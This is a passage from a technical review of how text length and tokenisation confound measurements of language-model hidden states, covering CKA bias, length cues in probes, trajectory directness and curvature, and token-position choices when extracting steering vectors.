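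Researchers can therefore use the cosine to separate content from length by comparing matched pairs with mismatched pairs that have the same token counts. In a study of translations, a mismatched pair could be an English sentence and the French translation of a different sentence. In the table, 200-token translations score 0.94 and mismatched texts of the same length score 0.31.

Subtracting μ, which researchers can estimate by averaging over many texts, brings the expected cosine of unrelated texts to zero at every length. This doesn't remove the effect of length for related texts, as the last column shows. Averaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens from every text keeps the noise from varying with text length, and is close to Mitra and Kumar's advice to equalise the pooled length. The remaining difference is that tokens in longer texts have had more context.

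### What CKA measures

CKA compares two sets of hidden states for the same n items, such as n sentences in two models or n tokens that occur in two texts. X holds one set, with a row for each item, and Y holds the other. After subtracting the mean of every column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain that this amounts to comparing two tables, each of which lists the dot products between all pairs of items in one set. The score is 1 if the two tables are the same up to a constant factor.

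Rotating all the states or multiplying them by one number leaves CKA unchanged. Mitra and Kumar wrongly claim that CKA is invariant under every invertible linear transformation, and that shifting all the states along μ is such a transformation. Suppose X has two uncorrelated features with equal variance, and Y is a copy in which one feature is ten times as large. This scaling is linear and invertible, but the CKA between X and Y is 0.71, not 1. A shift isn't a linear transformation, and it leaves CKA unchanged only because the states are centred first.

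The invariance they claim would also make CKA useless for their purpose. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with this invariance gives the same result for any two full-rank sets of states that have at least as many dimensions as items. With 4,096 dimensions and a few dozen tokens, such a score would be the same for nearly any input.

Kornblith and colleagues also note that linear CKA is the same as an older statistic, the RV coefficient. Mitra and Kumar report both for CodeLlama 7B, yet the coefficient of the length ratio is −0.37 for CKA and +0.51 for RV. Their two calculations must have differed, perhaps in the choice of tokens or in the centring, and that difference may explain the change of sign. The sign changes only for Python proximity. The length ratio explains less than 0.1% of the variance in the same model's raw CKA scores.

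### High CKA scores from unrelated data

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give an approximation for the CKA of two random, unrelated matrices. If both have N items and P dimensions, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

For states with 4,096 dimensions this gives:

| Number of items | CKA of unrelated random data |
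|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.995 |
| 200 | 0.953 |
| 2,000 | 0.672 |
| 20,000 | 0.170 |

Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so the vectors for any three items form an almost equilateral triangle. Two such triangles have almost the same shape, whatever the items mean.

Mitra and Kumar computed CKA on tokens that occur in both texts and required at least three such tokens per pair. For Mistral 7B they report an average of 0.9997 for both language pairs, which they interpret as nearly complete convergence between languages. With only a few shared tokens, however, random vectors could score almost as high. A score that is always close to 1 will also vary little with length, so the low R² for these sentence pairs isn't good evidence that CKA is unaffected by length.

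Missing centring has a similar effect. For many items with the shared vector μ left in, two unrelated sets have an expected score of about

‖μ‖⁴ / (‖μ‖⁴ + 2σ²‖μ‖² + σ⁴d)

This is 0.70 for ‖μ‖ = 10 and 0.999 for ‖μ‖ = 64, however many items the researcher collects. The CKA formula in Mitra and Kumar's paper has no centring step. If their code also omitted centring, that alone could explain scores near 1.

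A single extreme item can also dominate CKA, even with centring. If both token sets include a beginning-of-sequence token with a very large state, the two tables of dot products mostly reflect this token's distance from the others. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) recommends scores that use only the ranking of distances, because the share of outliers limits how much these scores can change.

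Real hidden states are less spread out than random vectors, so the table overstates the problem for some models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the baseline to the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the states vary substantially, rather than to the full width. That may be why CodeLlama 7B averaged only 0.65 between Python and the other languages, well below the values for random data, while CodeLlama 13B averaged 0.997 on the same problems. Without a baseline for each model, we cannot tell how much of that gap reflects a difference in convergence.

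### Debiasing and shuffling

Debiased CKA largely corrects the small-sample problem by leaving out each item's dot product with itself. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about zero for unrelated data. It needs at least four items, so it would be undefined for sentence pairs with only three shared tokens.

Murphy and colleagues compared brain recordings with two image-recognition networks. Ordinary CKA stayed nearly as high after they shuffled the recordings out of alignment with the images. Debiased CKA dropped to zero for the shuffled data. For the correct order, it was slightly positive with one type of recording and showed no similarity with the other. Without the shuffled control, the high ordinary scores would have looked like evidence that the networks resemble the brain.

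The same bias affects work on language models. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), methods that use CKA to detect whether one model derives from another often use few samples, in one case 200. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to averaged token states, or shuffling which items were paired, raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. Averages over tokens aligned better with the reference representations than single tokens did, as measured by debiased CKA, so the noise reduction from averaging is useful even though it complicates comparisons of length.

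Researchers can estimate the baseline by shuffling the rows of Y many times and recomputing the score each time. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this method because it also works for scores without a closed-form correction. Three items have only six possible orders, so shuffling cannot make a comparison that small reliable. When the rows are neighbouring tokens, it is safer to shuffle whole texts, because neighbouring tokens resemble one another and shuffling them individually also breaks up that structure.

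*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives a further correction that accounts for sampling both items and neurons. This matters for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. Researchers usually have all the entries of a language model's hidden states, so they need this correction only if they analyse a subset of them.

### Replies open to the criticised studies

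Mitra and Kumar direct their criticism at Wendler and colleagues (2024) and Schut and colleagues (2025), who argued that language models process other languages partly through English, and at Yin and colleagues (2025), who made a similar claim about Python. The formula gives these researchers a strong reply, because it lowers the similarity of a compact reference language. They can add that an R² across problems or sentences does not measure how much of the average closeness comes from length.

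Another reply is that some of the evidence may not depend on averaged cosines. Mitra and Kumar acknowledge that Schut and colleagues also used probes and the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state into words. If the logit lens was applied to single tokens' states, it involved no averaging over tokens, so unreliable averaged cosines would not undermine results based on it.

Mitra and Kumar reject only the special position of English and Python, not the claim that languages converge inside these models. Their evidence against that special position is weak, but their general warning is valid because text length does affect averaged cosines. A study that relies on these cosines should include mismatched pairs of equal length to determine whether length explains its results.

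### Length as a cue for probes

Length can mislead probes as well as similarity measures. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) showed an extreme case of this in RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019. They fine-tuned it on only the negative Yelp reviews longer than 127 tokens and the positive ones shorter than that. The model then classified 100% of test reviews correctly when they followed the same pattern and 0% when the pattern was reversed. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 56.0%, compared with 97.6% after training on all the reviews.

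Partial overlap in length reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When half of the training reviews were in a length range shared by both classes, accuracy was 75% on the ordinary test set and 43% on the reversed one.

Training updated all of these models' weights, which gave them more freedom than a probe has. One run was closer to probing because it trained only the classification head on top of the frozen encoder. It scored 98% when length agreed with the label and 51% when length conflicted with it. The frozen hidden states thus contained information about both length and sentiment, and the head used both. Each result comes from a single run.

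Dropping every review outside the shared range of lengths and retraining raised accuracy on the ordinary Yelp test set from 64.5% to 97.5% when the initial overlap was 25%. The method can't be used when there is no overlap, because it removes all the training data.

### A length control in a study of source evaluation

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied how models weigh conflicting sources in a workplace chat. One of their probes separates messages that soundly describe methods from messages with technical jargon that doesn't fit the task. They trained it on one of three subjects (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested it on another. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random message from one class scores higher than a random message from the other, where 0.5 is chance.

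The prompts with misplaced jargon were shorter in all three subjects. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a classifier using only length had an AUC of 0.81. The main probe had a mean AUC of 0.92, which fell to 0.79 after Pradhan and Goley removed a length direction from the hidden states. The 0.81 and 0.79 are not directly comparable, because the length classifier was trained and tested within each subject and its results pooled, while the probe was always tested on a subject it had not been trained on.

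Grouping the published results by the subject of the test gives a fairer comparison. Each probe figure here is the mean result of the two probes trained on the other subjects.

| Tested on | Mean tokens, jargon / sound | Length alone | Full probe | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 379 / 384 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Marketing | 418 / 444 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Public health | 438 / 479 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

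A rule that shorter prompts contain misplaced jargon points in the right direction in every subject, so it should transfer at close to the "length alone" values, which average about 0.76. The venture capital row is the best evidence that the probe detects more than length, because length is useless there and the probe still reaches 0.83. In the other two subjects, the drop after removing length suggests that the full probe benefited from it, although this may also have removed some information about the methods.

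The study also removed a direction for jargon density, the share of technical terms in a message. The mean AUC fell slightly in OLMo, from 0.92 to 0.89, but rose in Qwen 32B from 0.83 to 0.93. Sound messages had lower jargon density in two subjects and higher density in the third, so density was a misleading cue for a probe trained on some subjects and tested on others. Removing a cue can therefore improve a probe when the cue's correlation with the label reverses between the training and test data.

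A significance test for differences in length is a weaker control. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, trained probes to sort 1,128 questions into six levels of difficulty. They found no significant difference in length between the levels (p = 0.053) and concluded that length was unlikely to drive the results. They are probably right, since a p-value this close to the threshold in such a large sample implies only a small difference in average length. But a classifier trained on length alone would have shown directly how well length predicts the level.

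Their other baselines are more informative. The probes reached about 90%, compared with 73% for a classifier that saw only word frequencies, 62% for one that used sentence embeddings, and 16.7% for chance. Wording was clearly a much stronger cue than length could have been.

### Length-only baselines and matching

The token-count classifier used as a control for split words also gives a length-only baseline for whole texts. Grouping the counts into ranges allows for nonlinear relationships between length and class, such as one class having both the shortest and the longest texts. If the baseline is near chance, length alone can do little to distort the results.

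A high baseline shows that the probe could have used length, but not that it did. Researchers can check this by testing the probe on items whose length would predict the wrong class, as Baillargeon and Lamontagne did with their reversed test set. A probe that ignores length should do about as well on these items as on the rest.

Researchers can match whole texts on token count, as they can words, but because few texts have exactly the same count, they usually have to accept nearly equal lengths. Baillargeon and Lamontagne used a rougher version, keeping only the range of lengths that both classes share, but one class can still be longer on average within that range. Matching requires no assumption about how length affects the hidden states, but the finding then applies only to the lengths that both classes share.

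### Residualising and the loss of real signal

Residualising keeps all the texts and removes what length predicts. For hidden states, the researcher fits a linear regression for each entry on the training set,

h = a + bℓ + r

where ℓ is the token count, and trains the probe on the remainder r. In the training data, r has no linear correlation with length. The values of a and b from the training set then apply to the test set too, because fitting them on all the data would leak information.

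Pradhan and Goley instead projected out a single direction, given by the weights of a regression that predicts length from the hidden states. Removing that direction can leave others that also correlate with length, whereas removing the direction of b, which contains each entry's slope with length, leaves no linear correlation with length in the training data. After either projection, the researcher should train a new length predictor on the result and check that it fails on held-out texts.

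Both versions can remove real signal if length and label are correlated. Take a feature that equals +1 for one class and −1 for the other and has nothing to do with length. If the classes are equally common and the correlation between label and length is c, the regression gives length credit for part of the feature, and the gap between the class means shrinks from 2 to

2(1 − c²)

With c = 0.7, residualising removes about half of the gap, even though the feature does not depend on length. A drop in accuracy after residualising therefore does not prove that the probe was using length.

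Adding the label to the regression on the training set helps because the slope b then describes how the states change with length within a class. The researcher subtracts only bℓ. In the example, b would be zero and the feature would stay intact. This method requires texts of similar length in both classes, for the same reason that matching does. Without them, the researcher cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the label by calculation and needs new data.

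Sometimes length is part of the property being probed. Detailed answers are longer than brief ones, and hedged statements contain extra words. Removing length from a probe for detail removes some of what the label means, so researchers should decide before the analysis whether their claim is about detail in general or about detail among answers of equal length.

Residualising also does not remove one effect of averaging. In the model at the start of this section, the expected average is μ at every length, so the regression slope is zero and residualising changes nothing. But averages from shorter texts scatter more widely around μ. With σ√d = 64, an average over 50 tokens lies about 9 units from μ and an average over 200 tokens about 4.5. A nonlinear probe can infer length from that distance, and cosine similarity also depends on it. Averaging an equal number of tokens from every text removes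 this difference.

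## Measuring hidden-state trajectories of different lengths

Averaging hidden states discards their order, so researchers studying how the states change from step to step measure a trajectory instead. Most trajectory statistics depend on the number of steps, which in a trajectory across tokens depends partly on the tokeniser.

### Steps between layers and steps between tokens

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure steps of both kinds. For the hidden state hₜˡ at token t and layer l,

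step across tokens = ‖hₜˡ − hₜ₋₁ˡ‖

step across layers = ‖hₜˡ − hₜˡ⁻¹‖

A 32-layer model passes every token through all 32 layers, so its layer trajectories have the same length and are easy to compare. Comparing trajectories between models with different numbers of layers requires a baseline. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compares each word's trajectory with a baseline of 1,000 synthetic trajectories built from random vectors.

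The tokeniser can still affect a layer trajectory if the researcher averages the hidden states of a word's tokens. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) does this at every layer before measuring the path. If the tokens' states move partly independently of one another, averaging cancels some of that movement, and split words get shorter paths than single-token words.

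The rest of this section is about trajectories across tokens.

### Path length, displacement, directness and curvature

For a trajectory of N steps, the net displacement is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, Δ = ‖h_N − h₀‖. Directness, called straightness earlier, is D = Δ / L, where L is the path length. It is close to 0 when a long path ends near its start. Some studies report the inverse, L / Δ, as the length-to-chord ratio.

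Curvature describes how sharply the path bends. One measure is the cosine of the angle between two successive steps. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) calls this cosine "temporal curvature", although it is +1 when the path goes straight on and −1 when it turns back, so a higher value means less bending. Another measure is Menger curvature, which for three successive states is

κ = 4A / (abc)

where a, b and c are the sides of the triangle that the states form and A is its area. This equals one divided by the radius of the circle through the three states. Menger curvature depends on scale: if a tokeniser divides the same movement into steps half as long, with the same angles between them, κ doubles. The cosine stays the same.

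### Why longer paths are less direct

Suppose the trajectory is a random walk of N steps, each of length s. The path length is Ns, but the net displacement is only about s√N because the steps partly cancel. Directness is therefore about 1/√N.

If the states are independent points scattered around a mean, with no drift, any two of them are about equally far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. The first and last states are then about as far apart as two neighbours, while the path length is N times that distance, so directness is about 1/N.

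The table applies both models to one text that two tokenisers split into 100 and 150 tokens.

| Model of the path | 100 tokens, 99 steps | 150 tokens, 149 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | none |
| Random walk | 0.101 | 0.082 | −18% |
| Independent points | 0.0101 | 0.0067 | −34% |

The random-walk result holds even if the longer split ends no further from its starting point. If both trajectories have the same net displacement and the one from the longer split takes shorter random steps, its path is 23% longer and its directness is still 18% lower.

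Anderson (2026) reports in *The Geometry of Thought* that the cosine between successive steps is about −0.4 in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for every kind of reasoning task tested. Anderson suggests that attention and feed-forward layers push the state in opposing directions. But a sequence of independent points gives −0.5 without this mechanism, because each step starts from the random position where the previous one ended. The −0.4 may mostly reflect neighbouring tokens being different words.

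However, a cosine of −0.4 doesn't determine how directness depends on length. A random walk with independent noise added to each state also gives −0.4 if the squared length of the noise is twice that of a step of the walk, but its directness still falls roughly as 1/√N in long texts. Plotting log D against log N is more informative, since the slope is −1/2 for a random walk and −1 for independent points.

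The sampling interval matters for the same reason. If a researcher keeps every tenth state of a 1,000-token random walk, directness rises from 0.03 to 0.1, so values from studies with different intervals are not comparable. Sampling every tenth word would remove the effect of the tokeniser, but sampling every tenth token doesn't, because ten tokens cover less text when the tokeniser splits it more finely.

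An extreme first-token state can outweigh all of these effects. In a 100-token text whose other states are independent points about 70 units apart, a first state 1,000 units from the rest raises the directness from 0.01 to 0.13. The first token should usually be left out of trajectories that begin at the start of the input.

### Directness and difficulty in 1,500 problems

Models tend to give longer answers to harder problems, so any comparison of easy and hard problems has to account for length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) recorded hidden states while models worked on 500 competitive-programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

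They paired each of six reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family (Qwen, Llama or Phi) as a baseline. Two of the reasoning models share a baseline, so there are five baselines.

To put difficulty on a continuous scale, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted the success rates of 32 models with

P(model j solves problem i) = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

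where θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ the problem's difficulty. These difficulties agreed moderately with existing labels such as contest ratings, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56.

Each model attempted every problem five times. Gjølbye and colleagues saved the state at every tenth generated token in five layers and computed the directness of the reasoning before the answer. For each model and layer, they then fitted

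D̄ᵢ = β₀ + β₁ log Nᵢ + εᵢ

where D̄ᵢ is the mean directness for problem i over the five attempts and Nᵢ the mean number of tokens. The result of interest is the rank correlation between the residual εᵢ and difficulty. A tokeniser that produced 1.5 times as many tokens for every answer would not affect how the regression handles length, because log 1.5N is log N plus a constant.

Before the correction, harder programming problems had much less direct trajectories in the reasoning models, with a median correlation of −0.73. Afterwards the median was +0.41. These are the corrected medians for all three kinds of problem:

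| Problems | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal of sign in all three domains. The reversal is clear for programming and satisfiability, but in mathematics the reasoning models' median is close to zero and the baselines' median is still negative. Only programming clearly separates the two kinds of model. In satisfiability, the reasoning models' values range from −0.30 to +0.49 across layers, whereas in programming they are positive at every sampled layer.

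A second statistic, curvature variability, is the standard deviation of Menger curvature along the trace. On programming problems, its corrected correlation with difficulty was −0.52 for reasoning models and −0.02 for baselines, so the reasoning models' traces bent more evenly on harder problems.

Gjølbye and colleagues also removed the directions from which a linear probe could predict difficulty, and the corrected correlation for one model fell only from 0.4829 to 0.4828. This is weak evidence that those directions are irrelevant, because there were only three of them in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Removing them would barely change distances unless they accounted for an unusually large share of the movement.

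### The shape of the length correction

The regression assumes that directness falls linearly with log N, which is not true of either simple model. For example, if three random walks of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 steps have directness of 0.045, 0.022 and 0.011, the fitted line leaves residuals of about +0.002, −0.004 and +0.002. If the longest walk came from the hardest problem, its corrected directness would be higher than that of the 2,000-step walk, even though difficulty had no effect.

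In the programming data, Gjølbye and colleagues found little remaining rank correlation between corrected directness and length. The wrong curve therefore probably doesn't explain all of the +0.41, although a rank correlation can miss a U-shaped pattern like the one in the example.

They also tried other corrections and measured how well each agreed with the main one. Replacing log N with 1/√N gave nearly the same results, with an agreement of 0.96. Regressing log D on log N, the form that fits both simple models, gave an agreement of −0.003 for directness. Comparing problems within ranges of similar length gave −0.62. The gap between reasoning models and baselines in programming remained under all four methods but varied in size, so its direction is better supported than the figure of +0.41.

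Gjølbye and colleagues consider curvature variability more stable. But for the reasoning models on programming problems, they report medians of −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02 under the four methods. If these values are in the order the paper introduces the methods, the relationship almost disappears under the method that compares problems of similar length, which assumes the least about the shape of the curve. Curvature variability was also still moderately correlated with length after the main correction.

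### When difficulty causes length

A difficult problem may make a model try several approaches, which changes the trajectory and also lengthens it. Residualising on length then removes some of the real effect of difficulty, as it does with probes. If the relationships are linear and c is the correlation between difficulty and log length, the correction again leaves only 1 − c² of that effect, which is 36% for c = 0.8.

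In this linear case, the correction weakens a real effect but doesn't reverse it. However, the corrected figure shows only whether harder problems have more direct trajectories among problems with answers of equal length.

That comparison can mislead in another way. A hard problem may need a 10,000-token answer, but answers to easy problems rarely run that long, and those that do may be long because the model kept repeating itself. Repetition returns the hidden states to earlier positions, which lowers directness. Trajectories for harder problems could then look more direct only because the long answers to easy problems contain more repetition.

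One of the study's checks counts somewhat against this explanation. In programming, the corrected correlation was already present in the first tenth of the reasoning, which repetition late in the trace can't affect, and it changed by less than 0.05 from there to the end.

Gjølbye and colleagues also separated correct from incorrect attempts. In programming, the median for reasoning models was +0.40 among correct attempts and +0.10 among incorrect ones, compared with −0.11 and 0.00 for the baselines. The gap between reasoning models and baselines was much smaller among incorrect attempts.

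The five attempts at each problem would allow a more direct test. They have the same difficulty but different lengths, so a regression within problems estimates the effect of length separately from that of difficulty. The researcher could subtract the effect of length and then compare problems. Longer attempts at a problem may still differ from shorter ones in strategy, which could bias the estimate.

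### Where the reasoning ends

The reasoning models mark the start and end of their thinking with special tokens. The baselines have no such markers, so Gjølbye and colleagues used the text before the first sign of an answer: the first block of code, the first boxed result, or the first mention of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". A baseline that repeats the question's wording could trigger the last rule before doing any reasoning.

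These rules keep very different shares of the output. In programming, the median boundary came after 97% of the output for the reasoning model QwQ-32B but after 38% for its baseline, Qwen 2.5 32B. Short segments also contain fewer sampled states, which makes measurements of their directness noisier and can move a correlation towards zero.

When Gjølbye and colleagues used the whole output instead, the correlations changed by 0.009 on average and at most 0.028 for reasoning models, and by 0.090 on average and at most 0.221 for baselines. The gap of 0.45 in programming is larger than the largest of these changes, but the gaps of 0.16 in mathematics and 0.02 in satisfiability are smaller, so they are weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of model.

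### Aligning traces at the end or the start

Keeping only the last K tokens gives every trace of at least K tokens the same number of steps and aligns the traces at the answer. This is useful for studying what happens just before a model answers.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, applied this method to sequences of confidence values, one per token, which vary in length as hidden-state trajectories do. They trained a small network to predict from the last K values whether the answer was correct, with K between 4 and 2,048. They padded shorter traces on the left and used a mask. Predictions generally improved as K grew.

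With a larger K, the network receives more values but also earlier parts of the trace. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues moved a 64-token window along the traces and found that windows nearer the end generally predicted correctness better. But only long traces have windows far from the end, so the set of traces can change with the window's position. A network may also learn a trace's length from where the padding stops. Using only traces with at least K tokens prevents this, and Liu and colleagues did so when comparing the raw values with the network's representations.

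Cutting each trace to its first 25, 50 or 75% lets researchers compare traces at the same relative progress, for example to test whether successful and failed attempts have diverged by the halfway point. The cut traces still differ in length, though. A quarter of a 4,000-token trace is 1,000 tokens and a quarter of a 400-token trace is 100, so under either simple model their directness differs by the same factor as that of the full traces. Researchers also can't make this cut while the model is still writing, because they don't yet know the final length.

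Using a fixed number of tokens from the start avoids both problems. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) used hidden-state trajectories to predict whether a solution would be correct. They tested three Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 86 mathematics questions, half easy and half hard. The AUCs were 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 respectively when they used the first 20% of each solution, and 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 when they used the first 64 tokens, so differences in length do not explain the result.

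Question difficulty might explain much of this predictive performance. Given the models' success rates on easy and hard questions, using only whether a question was easy or hard would give an AUC of about 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80. The predictors include the solution's first hidden state, which can reflect the question itself.

When a plot averages many traces at each token position, the average at token 3,000 includes only traces at least that long, which come mostly from harder problems. A rise late in the curve can therefore come from the change in the set of problems. Furuya and Tanimura rescaled all traces to relative position, which keeps every trace in the average but means that the same point covers different amounts of text in different traces.

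### Sentences, turns and division by token count

A researcher can also take one state at the end of each sentence. The number of steps then depends on the writing and very little on the tokeniser, and the trajectory describes how the model's state changes from one sentence to the next. *Geometry of Divergence* takes one state per turn of a conversation. Long texts have more sentences than short ones, so directness still needs a correction for the number of steps.

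He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, used sentence boundaries to study text that a model writes after it has supported its answer. An editing model marked this surplus text for removal. The average displacement per sentence was 21.9 in the surplus and 44.9 in the rest. Longer sentences allow more displacement, so He and colleagues also divided each displacement by the sentence's token count, which gave 1.65 per token in the surplus and 2.83 in the rest.

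Dividing by token count suits a sum such as path length, because it gives the average step. Net displacement grows with the square root of the token count in a random walk and not at all for independent points, so dividing it by token count makes long sentences look too static. Here the hidden states for the surplus text moved less both with and without division. The true dependence on length probably lies between no growth and proportional growth, so sentence length is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

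An average step can still correlate with length for other reasons. Furuya and Tanimura's measure averages over token steps, giving more weight to the layers where each token's state changes most. When they tested how well it predicted whether answers were correct, token count was a competitive baseline. They then grouped one model's answers on one mathematics benchmark by length, and the measure still predicted correctness within the groups.

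### Other trajectory studies and length

Some measures don't grow with the length of the text because they cover only a fixed stretch of it. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) represents each word by the state at its last token. It fits a straight line to the states of the previous three words, extends it by one word and measures how far the actual state lies from that point. Larger distances were associated with slower human reading, but the size of the last step alone had the opposite relationship with reading time. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a local window, over which it computes curvature.

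*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) controls for length differently, by shuffling the tokens within each of 600 sequences. This destroys the meaning but keeps the token count and vocabulary the same. Trajectories straightened less across layers for the shuffled text, and length cannot explain that difference.

For models that reason in hidden vectors without writing words, *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) regresses correctness on how far the vectors drift, controlling for the number of hidden reasoning steps, and finds a weak association. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses total path length to measure a trajectory's complexity. This works for comparing runs with the same number of steps, but when the numbers differ, a run can score as more complex merely because it has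 more steps.

*Tracing the Traces* (2025) reports that incorrect answers often have longer total paths and that correct answers generally have larger net displacement. If the incorrect answers also contained more tokens, as they often do in reasoning models, length alone could produce their longer paths. It would not produce the larger net displacement of correct answers, because extra steps increase net displacement in a random walk and leave it unchanged in the independent-points model.

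Masoomi and colleagues also used trajectories to tell easy questions from hard ones by counting the principal components (the main directions of variation) needed to explain 95% of a trajectory's variance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the count averaged 155 for easy questions and 285 for hard ones, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.96.

This count tends to rise with the number of tokens. A trajectory of n states can vary in at most n − 1 directions, and for n independent points the count is nearly 95% of that maximum. Masoomi and colleagues excluded solutions that reached the limit of 1,200 tokens, which removed the truncated ones, and most of the gap remained. The remaining solutions still differed in length, and they did not repeat the 64-token test for this result or regress the count on length.

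Gjølbye and colleagues corrected a similar count for length, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance. In the reasoning models, its median correlation with difficulty fell from +0.65 to +0.18 in programming and from +0.58 to 0.00 in satisfiability. Length therefore accounted for most of the relationship. Masoomi and colleagues studied different models and problems, so their result may still hold after a correction for length. Counting components over an equal number of tokens would test this.

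Anderson also reports a count of this kind, at 95% of the variance and with no adjustment for length. For legal reasoning, it falls from 501 in the smaller Llama model to 274 in the larger one. For mathematics, it is 501 in both, which Anderson interprets as a structure that doesn't change with scale. But three identical values suggest a ceiling, perhaps set by the number of recorded points, in which case the count couldn't show a change. The cosines in the same study don't have this problem, because they don't automatically increase with the number of steps.

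## Extracting and applying steering vectors at matching token positions

Unlike a trajectory, which uses the states at many tokens, a steering vector usually comes from one token per prompt. The choice of tokens matters both when computing the vector and when adding it to the model's hidden states.

### What "the last token" is in each model

Researchers often read the hidden state at the last non-padding token of the prompt. In an instruction-tuned model, this token belongs to the chat template rather than the user's message, and different templates end with different tokens.

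Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, use Llama 3.1 8B, whose prompts end with a header that introduces the model's turn. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its header is almost the same, but the tokens are not:

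| Position from the end | Llama 3.1 8B | LLaDA 8B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | line break | line break |
| −2 | token that closes the header | line break |
| −3 | "assistant" | token that closes the header |
| −4 | token that opens the header | "istant" |

A script that reads index −3 in both models would take the closing token in LLaDA and the word "assistant" in Llama.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, has to allow for a similar shift when building a refusal vector. Akar reads the last token for Gemma, Llama and Qwen 2.5, but the fifth from the end for Qwen3, because Qwen3's template adds an empty reasoning block before the answer. If that block has four tokens, it moves the token at −1 to −5.

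Template-relative indexing numbers tokens from the edges of the template instead of the edges of the padded row. In LLaDA, Shnaidman and colleagues number the template tokens before the user's message from 0 to 5 and those after it from −7 to −1. Neither the message's length nor left padding changes these numbers. To compare models, the researcher also has to match tokens by role, for example by always reading the token that closes the header.

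In a causal model, only the positions after the message are useful. The template tokens before it have the same states for every message, so their difference of means is zero, apart from rounding. LLaDA's attention is bidirectional, so the states of those tokens can contain information about the message. When Shnaidman and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in three diffusion models, the best position in each was after the message, but some positions before it worked almost as well.

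### Four header tokens and 512 concepts

Davarmanesh and colleagues measured how much the choice among header tokens matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with a prefix that evoked a concept, for example an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. For each of 512 concepts, they trained another model to separate the hidden states of the two halves, derived a vector from it, and tested whether that vector steered Llama towards the concept.

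The table gives the share of concepts that they steered successfully. The "topophiles" are people who love a particular place.

| Token read | Moods | Fears | Experts | Personas | Topophiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token | 72.5% | 74.5% | 36.3% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 78.8% | 9.3% | 13.5% | 24.7% | 6.7% | 26.6% |
| Closing token | 99.0% | 10.3% | 54.7% | 62.5% | 20.0% | 49.3% |
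| Line break | 96.9% | 12.1% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 23.3% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 99.0% | 72.7% | 78.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% | 78.2% |

For moods, the closing token works almost perfectly and the opening token clearly worse, while the reverse is true for fears. A researcher who read only the closing token could have concluded that the model has no usable direction for nine fears out of ten. All four tokens come after the prompt and can attend to all of it, so the differences must come from what the model stores at each one. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with four other ways of computing the vector, including a plain difference of means.

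The last row comes from a rule that picks a token separately at each layer. It takes the header token that attends most to the prefix:

t* = argmaxₜ maxₚ Σⱼ Aₜⱼ(p)

where p is a prompt with the prefix, j runs over the prefix's tokens, and Aₜⱼ(p) is the attention weight from header token t to prefix token j. Trying every combination of four tokens over 32 layers would take 4³² tests.

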